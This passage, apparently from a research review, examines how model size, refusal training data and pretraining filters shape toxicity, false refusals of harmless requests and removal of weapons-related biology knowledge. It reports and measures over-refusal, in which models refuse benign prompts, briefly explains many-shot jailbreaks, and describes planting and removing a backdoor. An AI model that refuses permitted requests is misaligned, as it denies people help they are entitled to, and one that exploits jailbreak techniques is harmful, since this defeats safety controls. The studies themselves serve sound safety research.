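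Instruction-tuned models also differ little in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), which used prompts from ToxiGen and classed 33.7% of the output of Llama 3.2 3B as toxic, compared with 39.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. The smallest model wrote the least toxic text, but it belongs to a different release from the 8B model, so the six-point gap between them could have causes other than size. In a broader assessment, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found fairly low toxicity in most of the models it tested, and no substantial difference between open and proprietary ones. None of these three studies isolates model size, so the controlled evidence still comes mainly from older base models.

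### Whether recognition and toxic generation share a cause

Larger models may both recognise toxicity better and generate more of it because they model text more closely. Recognising an insult helps a model predict what follows it, and the same information can help a probe detect the insult or the model label it. The Gopher family fits this account, since its largest model was the best at labelling toxic comments and among those whose continuations most closely matched the toxicity of the prompt. Rae and colleagues also suggest that responding in kind to toxic text may help models built to detect it. The dialogue results add support, since following context closely would explain why larger models become more toxic after abuse and less toxic after polite conversation.

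The experiments measured how toxicity changes with size, prompt and instruction. Closer modelling of the training data may explain these changes and also help models recognise toxic text, but both claims are inferences. A direct test would check whether the models that predict abusive text most accurately also write and recognise it most readily.

Some evidence points against a single cause. In Gopher, the tendency to follow toxic openings had levelled off by 7.1B parameters, when the models still labelled comments no better than chance. In Pythia, toxicity barely rose after 2.8B, while Wu and Wei's probes of Qwen2.5 kept improving up to 72B. These differences are compatible with the account if matching a tone takes less knowledge than judging a difficult case, and if labelling also depends on learning the task from examples. In that case, closer modelling only partly explains recognition.

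In the original sentences of RealToxicityPrompts, the toxic part is usually confined to one half, so Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between the toxicity of the first and second halves. If a model reproduced these sentences perfectly, its continuations would therefore be no more toxic after a toxic opening than after a non-toxic one.

The team sampled equally from each level of toxicity, which probably explains much of this. A highly toxic sentence with a clean first half must have a toxic second half, which lowers the correlation between the halves, so the correlation may well be positive in ordinary web text. In the Gopher tests, the models also wrote well past the end of the sentence, and an abusive comment is likely to stay abusive for more than one sentence.

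## Model size and refusals of harmful and harmless requests

Studies disagree about whether larger chat models make fewer false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 3 models from 1B to 405B and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B, and found no consistent relationship between size and false refusal rate. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models in a family make fewer false refusals after training that teaches them to reflect on a request first. Neither result is very informative without the refusal rate for harmful requests, which explains a good part of the disagreement.

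### Comparisons of released models

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Llama 3.2 1B fully complied with 78.43% of the harmless prompts in *FalseReject*, while Llama 3.1 405B fully complied with only 56.28%. If careful partial answers also count as successes, the scores rise to 86.60% and 74.56%, which means the small model flatly refused about 13% of the prompts and the large one about 25%. Refusals therefore account for about 12 points of the 22-point gap, and the large model's more frequent partial answers account for the other 10.

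The two models also belong to different releases, so their post-training may differ as much as their size. A bigger problem is that the comparison of released models uses only harmless prompts. Mistral 7B did very well on these, complying with 82.14% and flatly refusing almost none. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested the next version of that model and three others of similar size on both harmless and harmful requests. The table's d′ values use the average of the two harmful columns.

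| Released chat model | Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless requests answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 4% | 83% | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 4% | 74% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 25% | 90% | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 78% | 89% | 0.6 |

Mistral and Qwen2.5 answer about the same share of harmless requests, but Mistral also answers most of the harmful ones. A ranking based on harmless prompts alone would put them side by side. The four models are nearly the same size, so size can't explain why the share of harmful requests they answer ranges from about 4% to 74%. (The harmful requests here are not edited versions of the harmless ones, so these d′ values reflect an easier distinction than the matched prompts in XSTest.)

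Scoring rules can also favour one model size over another. Deniz and colleagues mention trade-offs involving model size among their findings in *aiXamine*, but their over-refusal tests count replies that claim ignorance as failures. A small model has less knowledge, so it could score worse on over-refusal without being any more cautious.

Commercial models are of little help in measuring the effect of size because their developers rarely disclose parameter counts. Companies sell models in tiers, and the cheaper tier is probably smaller, but it may also have different post-training or a different filter in front of it. If a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests) gave a lower false refusal rate for the top tier, readers could not tell how much of the difference was due to size. Jordan found large differences in false refusals among six commercial models,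 but nobody outside the companies can plot those rates against size.

### The same safety training at different sizes

A fairer test gives base models of different sizes the same post-training. Si and colleagues did this with 15 base models from 2B to 70B, using 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. One version of the training data used plain refusals. In the others, either the model itself or GPT-4 wrote a short reflection on the request to go before the refusal. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family.

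| Family and sizes | OR-Bench harmless answered, plain refusals | OR-Bench harmless answered, GPT-4 reflections | XSTest harmless answered, GPT-4 reflections | XSTest harmful answered, GPT-4 reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 2B and 7B | 68%, 64% | 83%, 75% | 79%, 90% | 12%, 2% |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 71%, 64% | 73%, 72% | 91%, 90% | 20%, 5% |
| Llama 1, 7B and 13B | 48%, 26% | 62%, 41% | 91%, 89% | 2%, 1% |
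| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | 74%, 46% | 80%, 68% | 92%, 96% | 3%, 0% |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 43%, 33% | 63%, 50% | 92%, 88% | 3%, 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 53%, 29% | 68%, 46% | 92%, 86% | 2%, 0% |
| Falcon, 7B and 40B | 61%, 25% | 82%, 51% | 95%, 93% | 6%, 2% |

Reflections from GPT-4 reduced false refusals in all 15 models, but larger models did not consistently end up with fewer of them. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the smallest model in every family answered the most harmless prompts, both with plain refusals and with GPT-4's reflections. On XSTest, the largest model did better than the smallest in only two of the seven families. The largest model usually improved more, however. On XSTest, it gained more from GPT-4's reflections than the smallest model did in six families, often because it had answered fewer harmless prompts to begin with.

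The larger model also gave fewer harmful answers in every family (last column). XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts are matched, so d′ is informative. With GPT-4's reflections, d′ rises from 2.0 to 3.3 between the two Gemma 1 models and from 2.2 to 2.9 between the two Gemma 2 models. The gains in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Falcon are between 0.2 and 0.3, small enough to be chance with 200 harmful prompts. d′ can't be calculated for the other two families, because the 70B model in each gave no harmful answers. So the larger models were more cautious and at least as good at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, with the clearest improvement from 2B to 7B or 9B.

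Changing the training data can reverse the effect of model size on caution. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned small and large base models on two general datasets, Tulu 3 (a broad collection of instructions and answers) and OpenThoughts (reasoning examples generated by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1). The table gives the useful safety rate, which counts safe partial answers as successes, on AdvBench's harmful requests and *FalseReject*'s harmless ones.

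| Base model | Harmful, after Tulu 3 | Harmless, after Tulu 3 | Harmful, after OpenThoughts | Harmless, after OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99.2% | 70.1% | 66.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 65.5% | 32.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.2% | 66.4% | 43.3% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 57.4% | 17.1% | 97.3% |

After fine-tuning on Tulu 3, the larger models refused more harmless prompts than the smaller ones. The larger models fine-tuned on OpenThoughts instead complied with more requests of all kinds, including most of the harmful ones. The same two Qwen base models therefore show opposite size trends depending on their fine-tuning data. Some of the smaller models' apparent safety after OpenThoughts may be poor answers that the judge model did not count as compliance, but this wouldn't explain why the trend reverses after Tulu 3.

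Adding *FalseReject*'s reasoning examples to OpenThoughts raised both scores to at least 97% at every model size. These examples teach a model to answer only the safe reading of a prompt. Such partial answers raise both scores, so the near-perfect results are weak evidence that the models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### How examples of refusals set the threshold

Kim and Kim studied which part of a training example causes false refusals. They divided refusals into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the refusals. After training on statements with explanations, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The version trained on explanations alone gave the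 steps and still warned against blowing up a house.

The improvement appeared at every model size tested. The table combines results for seven models, with d′ again calculated from the average of the two harmful test sets.

| Model | Harmless answered, statement and explanation | Harmless answered, explanation only | d′, statement and explanation | d′, explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 69% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
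| Gemma 2 9B | 48% | 68% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48% | 69% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 71% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49% | 76% | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 65% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 71% | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Removing the statement raised the share of harmless requests answered by 19 to 27 percentage points, while a 24-fold increase in the size of Qwen2.5 changed that share by no more than 2 points when the statement was present. The explanation-only models still answered few harmful requests, at most 3% of those in AdvBench and 10% of those in MaliciousInstruct. The smallest model had the 10% rate.

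Size matters more when the training data contains only explanations. In all three families, d′ rises by 0.4 to 0.6 from the smallest model to the largest, about twice as much as when the data also includes the fixed statement. One possible reason is that the statement teaches a model to react to single words, so a larger model's better understanding of the request doesn't help. Kim and Kim found some support for this in Llama 3.1 8B. They inspected which words in harmless prompts most influenced the model's reply, and judged them relevant to the meaning in over 97% of cases after explanation-only training, but in about 10% after training with the statement.

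The d′ gains are tentative because they depend on very low rates of harmful compliance, which vary with the judge. Llama 3.3 70B judged the replies in the table. When Kim and Kim used GPT-5.1 instead, it classified fewer answers as harmful, and the explanation-only d′ for Llama 3.1 8B rises from 2.1 to 2.8, slightly above the table's value for the 70B model.

The best evidence that post-training sets the threshold comes from varying the number of refusals in one model's training data. Kim and Kim trained Llama 3.1 8B on bare refusal statements, first with 256 harmful requests and then with 2,048. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 46% to 18%, and the average share of harmful ones fell from 2.5% to 0.5%. These rates give a d′ of 1.9 and 1.7 respectively, so the model became much more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. When the model was trained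 on explanations alone, the extra examples made almost no difference to false refusals.

The wording of the examples also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation lowered the share of harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 65% to 45%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. The model answered 55% of harmless requests when the examples used fifteen different refusal statements, compared with 40% when they used a single fixed one. Explanations that named the requested act raised the share to 75%, from 63% with generic ones, but also made the model comply with harmful requests slightly more often. If an opening always accompanies harmful requests, it seems to become a habit that sensitive words can trigger.

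This habit can depend on a single word. In another experiment, Kim and Kim used the refusal statement only in training examples whose request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama 3.1 8B answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo. For "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal", it answered 88% to 90% of the corresponding harmless questions. A single refusal threshold is therefore a simplification, since a model can refuse harmless requests more often for one word than for another. More varied training examples should make it less likely to rely on individual words.

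None of these experiments changed the pretraining data, so they don't test whether a different corpus would make the threshold easier to set well. Kim and Kim's largest model has 72 billion parameters, and full-scale post-training uses far more data than a few hundred refusals. One refusal format may have a weaker effect when a developer mixes it with millions of other examples.

### Refusals involving particular groups

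A model's threshold for refusing can also depend on which people a text is about. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to detoxify hateful posts by removing the abuse while keeping the meaning. This request is harmless even though the posts are harmful, so a refusal is a false one. They also counted replies that completed the task but added moral advice. False refusal rates in English ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the dataset.

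For each kind of target, they compared its share of the refused posts with its share of all the posts:

bias ratio = share of refused posts / share of all posts

A ratio above 1 means models refuse posts about the group disproportionately often. Across the nine models and three English datasets, the ratio averaged 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. However, the ratio doesn't control for how abusive the posts are. Refused posts generally had higher toxicity scores than the average post, so a group that attracts harsher abuse could have a high ratio even if the models treated all groups alike.

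Im and colleagues conclude that false refusals are largely independent of model size. Their evidence is weak because the small and large models come from different generations. For example, they compare Gemma 2 9B with Gemma 3 27B, and Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3 30B. The models' ranking by refusal rate also depends on the dataset. Mixtral 8x7B had the lowest rate of the nine models on one dataset, at 3.7%, and the highest on another, at 32.5%.

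### How models word their refusals

Models that refuse equally often may still refuse in different ways. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 recent models and sorted the refusals by whether they gave no reason or cited inability, the developer's policy or ethics. The models complied fully or partly with 21% of the requests. When they refused, most of the models usually gave an ethical reason, which puts the blame on the user. They often offered or provided a safer alternative but did little else to soften the refusal.

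The study includes two pairs of models, each from the same family and generation (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen3 8B and 32B), and reports that the reasons and wording of refusals vary systematically with both size and family. It contains no harmless requests, so it can't show which model in each pair distinguishes more finely between harmful and harmless ones. It does show that phrase matching could distort comparisons by size.

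### Red teaming and self-correction

Earlier work suggests that size starts to help once post-training has taught a model to avoid harm. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews two studies by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic. The first, from 2022, examined red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful replies. Between 2.7B and 52B parameters, larger models were harder to provoke if they had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Models without this training showed no trend with size.

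Red teaming measures only how models respond to harmful requests. In Si and colleagues' study, larger models gave fewer harmful answers but, in most families, also refused more harmless prompts. A red team would find such models harder to provoke. The 2022 result could therefore reflect a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, greater caution, or both.

The second study, from 2023, found that moral self-correction, a model's ability to avoid harmful or biased output when told to, emerges at 22B parameters. Similarly, Askell and colleagues found that polite sample conversations reduced toxicity most in models of 12B parameters and above. Both effects depend on how well a model follows instructions, and larger models of that period followed them better.

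Newer small models can correct some false refusals when asked to think first. Si and colleagues told five released chat models to explain each request step by step before answering it. The share of XSTest's harmless prompts that Gemma 2B answered rose from 48% to 54%, and the larger Gemma 7B gained more, rising from 52% to 68%. Three Llama models of 7B and 8B gained 6 to 10 points, and no model answered more than 1% of the harmful prompts. These results don't refute the 22B figure, because avoiding false refusals is a different task from avoiding bias, but they show that a prompt can reduce false refusals in models of 8B parameters or fewer.

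Larger models aren't clearly more resistant to jailbreaks. Canale cites one study that found no correlation between size and resistance within model families from 7B to 70B parameters. In another, many-shot jailbreaks worked on larger models with fewer examples. These attacks fill the prompt with sample conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Learning quickly from examples can make a model easier to jailbreak this way, although it also helps the model follow safety instructions.

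### The effort needed to correct a model

Canale asks a related question: whether larger models take more work to correct. The paper models the effort B needed to bring one kind of failure below a fixed level as a power law in model size N:

B(N) = a N^α

If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than model size. To estimate α, Canale ran a preregistered pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, measuring effort as the computation needed for fine-tuning.

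| Failure to be corrected | α | Result under the pilot's rule |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | Effort grows more slowly than size |
| Risky dispositions that the model states | 0.48 | Effort grows more slowly than size |
| Sycophancy | 0.89, or 0.83 with two extra runs at 72B | Undetermined |
| A planted backdoor | – | Undetermined |

An α of 0.48 means that the 72B model, which is 144 times as large as the smallest, needed about 11 times as much computation. If the computation needed to process an example is proportional to model size, the 72B model needed only about a thirteenth as many examples. This could help explain why Si and colleagues' larger models became more cautious than their smaller ones after training on the same 200 refusals. In Canale's reanalysis of public data on Pythia classifiers, the computation needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% also grew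 more slowly than model size, with an α of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78).

These are early results from a single author. The pilot used two-choice questions and fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Its slopes got steeper toward the largest models, approaching 1, so the averages may be too optimistic for models above 72B. The results for false answers and stated dispositions replicated in Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, but the result for stated dispositions depended on the smallest model.

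Canale trained a backdoor into the models, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor at any model size. Safety training that did not target the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

None of the four failures is a refusal, so the pilot doesn't measure how hard it is to teach models of different sizes to refuse the right requests. The results for refusals could differ from the pilot's, because adding more of Kim and Kim's bare refusal statements made Llama 3.1 8B answer fewer harmful requests, but each further gain in safety came with many more false refusals. A study of the effort needed to correct refusals would have to hold fixed both the rate of harmful requests answered and the rate of false refusals.

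## What removing harmful text from the training corpus does

Removing harmful text from the pretraining corpus makes a base model's writing less toxic, but also makes the model slightly worse at recognising toxicity, or considerably worse if the filter is very strict. Filters aimed at dangerous technical knowledge have worked better. Each of the main experiments used a single model size, 1.5B parameters for toxicity and 6.9B for technical knowledge.

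### How a filter works

A pretraining corpus usually starts as billions of web pages, which developers then filter. The method that takes the least compute is to drop every page from a list of blocked sites, such as pornography sites, without reading the text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that this URL filtering is the first step in producing FineWeb, a public web corpus.

A word list filters text by the words it contains. The original version of C4, a widely used corpus of English web pages, left out every page that contained at least one word from a public list of obscene words.

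A classifier scores each document as a whole, usually from 0 to 1, and the developer removes those above a chosen cut-off. Suppose an abusive rant scores 0.92 and a news story quoting a threat scores 0.6. A cut-off of 0.9 removes only the rant, while a cut-off of 0.5 removes both. The documentation for Perspective API suggests cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

The filter's cut-off is a threshold like the one a chat model uses to refuse requests. A false refusal affects one conversation, but the model never learns from a document that the filter wrongly removes.

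Developers also filter for quality, but these filters are poor at catching harmful text. Many are simple rules about form, such as requiring that most words contain a letter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that one common set of rules accepted some deliberately corrupted documents more often than the clean versions, sometimes because the corruption had replaced a brief refusal with a fluent answer.

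### Filtering for a current model

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company prepared the corpus for Beam, an open mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters (23.4 billion active). Reflection AI filtered out harmful content and personal information, but most of the text it discarded was repetitive or low-quality. The table covers the English web text, except for pages on mathematics, code and science, which the company handled separately.

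| Stage | English web text left, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| After removing exact copies and sorting by subject | 100.8 |
| After removing near-copies | 47.0 |
| After rules about form | 14.9 |
| After a quality classifier | 6.7 |

Only about 7% of the text remained after all the stages. When filters discard this much text, a small bias in one of them can remove a lot of useful material. Reflection AI found that a standard set of filtering rules, at the usual settings, would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in its selected web pages on mathematics, code and science.

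Quality classifiers can also reject good writing about unpleasant subjects. Reflection AI tested for this and other weaknesses with a small set of hand-picked documents, some well written but on taboo topics. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier for educational text, had an AUROC of 0.52 on this set, barely better than guessing. Reflection AI's own classifier reached 0.91. The documents were chosen to be difficult, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary web pages.

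Outsiders often cannot judge how filtering out harmful text affected a developer's model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that several leading developers had mentioned such filtering, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

### Toxicity filters at different cut-offs

The most thorough public test of toxicity filters is by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on a different version of C4 or the Pile. Their starting version of C4 had not been filtered with C4's original word list. They scored documents with Perspective API and removed those above a cut-off of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They also tested the word list and an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

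They measured recognition by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples and testing it on Social Bias Frames (offensive posts and stereotypes), ToxiGen, and two rounds of DynaHate, a hate speech dataset built to be hard for classifiers. They measured generation with RealToxicityPrompts, without fine-tuning, and tested question answering on about 30 datasets.

The table gives the results for C4. The recognition column is a plain average of the four AUROC scores, and the toxicity columns show how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

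| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Recognition, average AUROC | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (scores below 0.06 removed) | 92% | 0.901 | 88% | 50% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0.889 | 85% | 42% | 0 |
| Cut-off 0.95 | 98% | 0.883 | 84% | 42% | +0.2% |
| Cut-off 0.9 | 95% | 0.881 | 81% | 40% | −0.7% |
| Cut-off 0.7 | 86% | 0.875 | 71% | 35% | −1.2% |
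| Cut-off 0.5 | 76% | 0.873 | 65% | 30% | −2.0% |
| Cut-off 0.3 | 61% | 0.843 | 55% | 20% | −2.7% |
| Word list | 79% | 0.873 | 75% | 32% | not reported |

As the filter gets stricter, the models write less toxic text and get worse at recognising it. At a cut-off of 0.5, recognition drops by only 0.016 AUROC, while toxic output after non-toxic prompts falls by more than a quarter. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 reduces toxic output further but nearly triples the loss in recognition.

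Most of that loss was on the hardest tests. Between no filter and a cut-off of 0.3, AUROC fell by only 0.009 on ToxiGen and 0.018 on Social Bias Frames, but by 0.069 and 0.086 on the two rounds of DynaHate. A strict filter removes text such as mild insults and quoted abuse, which a model may need to learn from to handle difficult cases. The losses remained after fine-tuning on labelled examples, even though such fine-tuning had made up for large differences in model size in other studies.

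The word list was less effective than the classifier. On C4, it kept about as much text as the classifier's 0.5 cut-off and hurt recognition equally, but the resulting model produced toxic text for 75% of toxic prompts instead of 65%. On the Pile, it had about the same effect on recognition and generation as the 0.5 cut-off, but removed 29% of the text instead of 19%.

Filtering the Pile gave the same trade-off in a weaker form. At a cut-off of 0.3, filtering removed about 40% of the text from both C4 and the Pile. Toxic output after toxic prompts fell by 30 percentage points for models trained on C4 but only by 10 for those trained on the Pile. One possible reason is that documents in the Pile are 2.4 times as long on average, and a single score for a long document can miss a toxic passage.

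Part of the fall in toxic output may be an artefact of using Perspective API both to filter the corpus and to score the models' text. If the classifier wrongly flags neutral writing about gay people, the filter removes such writing, the model produces less of it, and the toxicity score improves. Longpre and colleagues did not have people check the generated text, so the size of this effect is unknown. It probably does not explain the whole drop, since most of the text Perspective API flags is toxic.

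### The inverse filter

Removing the least toxic 8% of C4 improved toxicity recognition on all four tests and raised average question-answering performance by 1.7%. It also made the model's writing more toxic, especially after non-toxic prompts. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend such inverse filters to developers who mainly want a model to recognise toxicity.

The improvement is promising but small, and it comes from training only one model on each version of the corpus. The published results allow a rough check on chance variation because they include two sets of scores for models trained on unfiltered C4, one from the toxicity experiments and one from the quality experiments. These scores differ by 0.019 on Social Bias Frames, almost as much as the inverse filter's apparent gain on that test. But the averages over all four tests differ by only 0.001, so the average gain of 0.012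 is more believable than the gain on any one test.

An inverse filter raises the proportion of toxic documents by removing bland ones, so the model trains on each remaining document slightly more often. The benefit could therefore come from training on more abuse or from training on less of whatever the blandest pages contain, perhaps product listings and boilerplate. Question answering also improves, though it has little to do with abuse, which suggests that removing the bland pages accounts for at least part of the benefit.

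### Quality filters

Removing low-quality text had nearly the opposite effect of removing toxic text. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that gives low scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and high scores to everything else. They tested four cut-offs, removing documents that scored above each one, and an inverse filter that removed the text rated best.

| Quality filter on C4 | Text kept | Change in recognition | Change in toxic generation | Change in question answering |
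|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (best text removed) | 73% | −0.9% | +9.7% | −3.1% |
| Cut-off 0.975 | 91% | −0.1% | +7.3% | +2.5% |
| Cut-off 0.95 | 84% | +1.1% | +10.4% | +1.0% |
| Cut-off 0.9 | 73% | +1.2% | +11.1% | +1.2% |
| Cut-off 0.7 | 46% | +1.8% | +9.6% | +0.7% |

The strictest filter discarded more than half of C4, yet the model got better at recognising toxicity. So losing text does not in itself weaken recognition, and toxicity filters probably weaken it because of the kind of text they remove.

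The reason quality filters make a model's writing more toxic is less obvious. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores tend to have better quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. Books are the clearest example, since they are well edited but contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources in the Pile. A filter that favours book-like text could therefore increase the share of toxic text. This cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality text also made models generate more toxic text.

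Part of the increase may be due to chance. The unfiltered C4 model scored slightly higher on toxic generation in the toxicity experiments than in the quality experiments. Measured against the higher scores, the five increases shrink to between 3% and 6%.

All of these filter experiments used 1.5B models. Longpre and colleagues also trained models with 20 million parameters, but only to study the age of the training data. Each year between the date of the pretraining text and the date of the test lowered scores by an average of 0.41 points for the 1.5B models and 0.08 for the 20M models. Filtering might also affect larger models more, but this study does not show whether it does.

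In trial runs for Beam, Reflection AI divided its English web text into twenty quality levels and tested how many to keep. Keeping the top three worked best at the smallest scale, and keeping the top six worked best at the largest scales. Larger training runs may therefore benefit from looser filters. However, these trials measured how well models predicted text, not how they handled harm, and the number of training tokens grew along with the models.

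### Choosing a whole corpus

A developer can also reduce toxic text by choosing different sources. Rae and colleagues compared two 1.4B-parameter models, one trained on C4 and the other on MassiveText, the collection used for Gopher. They judged that how a corpus is built is likely to matter more than model size. The two collections differ in both sources and filters, so this comparison can't isolate which difference matters.

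Other results make their judgement plausible. In the Pythia family, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation rose by 12 percentage points between the 70M and 12B models. At a fixed model size, the strictest filter on C4 changed the equivalent share by 22 points for non-toxic prompts and 30 for toxic ones. The two studies used different prompts and numbers of continuations, so the comparison is rough. Different unfiltered corpora can also have similar effects. Longpre and colleagues' models trained on the full Pile and the full C4 differed by less than 5 points on either kind of prompt and recognised toxicity about equally well.

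In 2023, Meta chose not to remove toxic text from Llama 2's training data. It wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and was concerned that heavy filtering could erase text about some demographic groups. Meta also claimed that keeping the toxic text meant the chat model needed fewer examples during safety training. It did not publish a comparison with a filtered Llama 2, so this claim is a developer's observation rather than an experimental finding.

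BeanCounter, a dataset that Siyan Wang and Bradford Levy released in 2024, contains about 159 billion tokens from companies' financial disclosures, where abuse is rare. Wang and Levy continued pretraining two existing models on this text, and toxic generation fell by 18% to 33%, although they had removed nothing from the models' original training data. The models' writing may have become less toxic simply because they had learned to write more like a company report, so the result is weak evidence about filtering. It does show that a developer can reduce toxicity without training a new model from scratch.

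### Removing technical knowledge

Filtering has a clearer benefit when the target is a body of facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9B-parameter models with the same architecture as Pythia on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more specialised text in a shorter final stage called annealing.

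The filter first searched every training document for technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. Llama 3.3 70B had extracted these terms from scientific papers on the target topics. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the corpus without further checks. A small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge.

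The team tested the full two-step filter and a stricter version that removed every document with two or more listed terms. The stricter version discarded 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. Most of these were probably harmless. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier would have removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about one in nine of those caught by the word list. The team repeated a little of the text that remained after filtering so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

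O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Each question has four possible answers, and the test itself contains nothing dangerous. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the options. Guessing gives 25% on either version.

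| Filter in pretraining, then annealing | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | Weapons-related biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | LAMBADA | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Word list, word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Word list, two-step | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Two-step, two-step | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
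| Two-step, word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 48.9% | 56.2% |

Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance with every filter when answers were scored separately. On multiple-choice questions, they still scored 9 to 12 points above chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for answering them.

The side effects were small. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, fell by at most 1.8 points. The average over the four general tests fell by half a point with the strictest filter and rose with the others. One filtered model gained 7 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. There is no obvious reason why removing biology text should improve this score, so differences of a few points between these models may be due to chance. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could affect models in ways that standard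 tests miss.

Filtering was also harder to undo than safety training. When fine-tuned on 305 million tokens of papers about the forbidden topics, the filtered models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to quickly undo one of the leading post-training methods, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

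The protection disappears when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about a paper well when given its abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore find and use knowledge that its developer had kept out of the corpus. The study did not test whether filtered models could still recognise a dangerous biology request, and it used models of only one size.

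### Why knowledge is easier to remove than toxicity

Reviews published in 2026 have found filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for behaviours such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because technical facts are precise and appear in few documents, so a model that is never trained on those documents is unlikely to infer them. Producing an insult or trying to comply with a harmful request doesn't require such precise knowledge, so a model can pick up the tendency from many kinds of text.

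The two sets of experiments fit this explanation. Removing 8% to 9% of documents lowered scores on the harder version of the weapons-related biology test nearly to the level of guessing. A model trained on C4 with 39% of the data removed still wrote something toxic in at least one of 25 attempts for 55% of toxic prompts. Ordinary text contains plenty of anger, contempt and crude words, and a toxic prompt supplies some of what the filter removed, as the abstracts did for biology.

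O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove harmful content in general. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and prompts with several examples of harmful answers could still get around their safety training.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is still a hypothesis. No study has filtered the same corpus for both toxicity and technical knowledge and compared the results in models of several sizes. The two kinds of filter also differ in accuracy, because technical terms identify a topic more reliably than rude words identify abuse.

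Recognising toxicity, however, probably depends partly on knowing how people use slurs and coded insults. If so, a toxicity filter removes some of that knowledge while leaving much of the model's tendency to write abuse, which would explain why the strictest filter lowered performance on DynaHate so much. Filters that remove individual tokens instead of whole documents might preserve more of the harmless text around the abuse.

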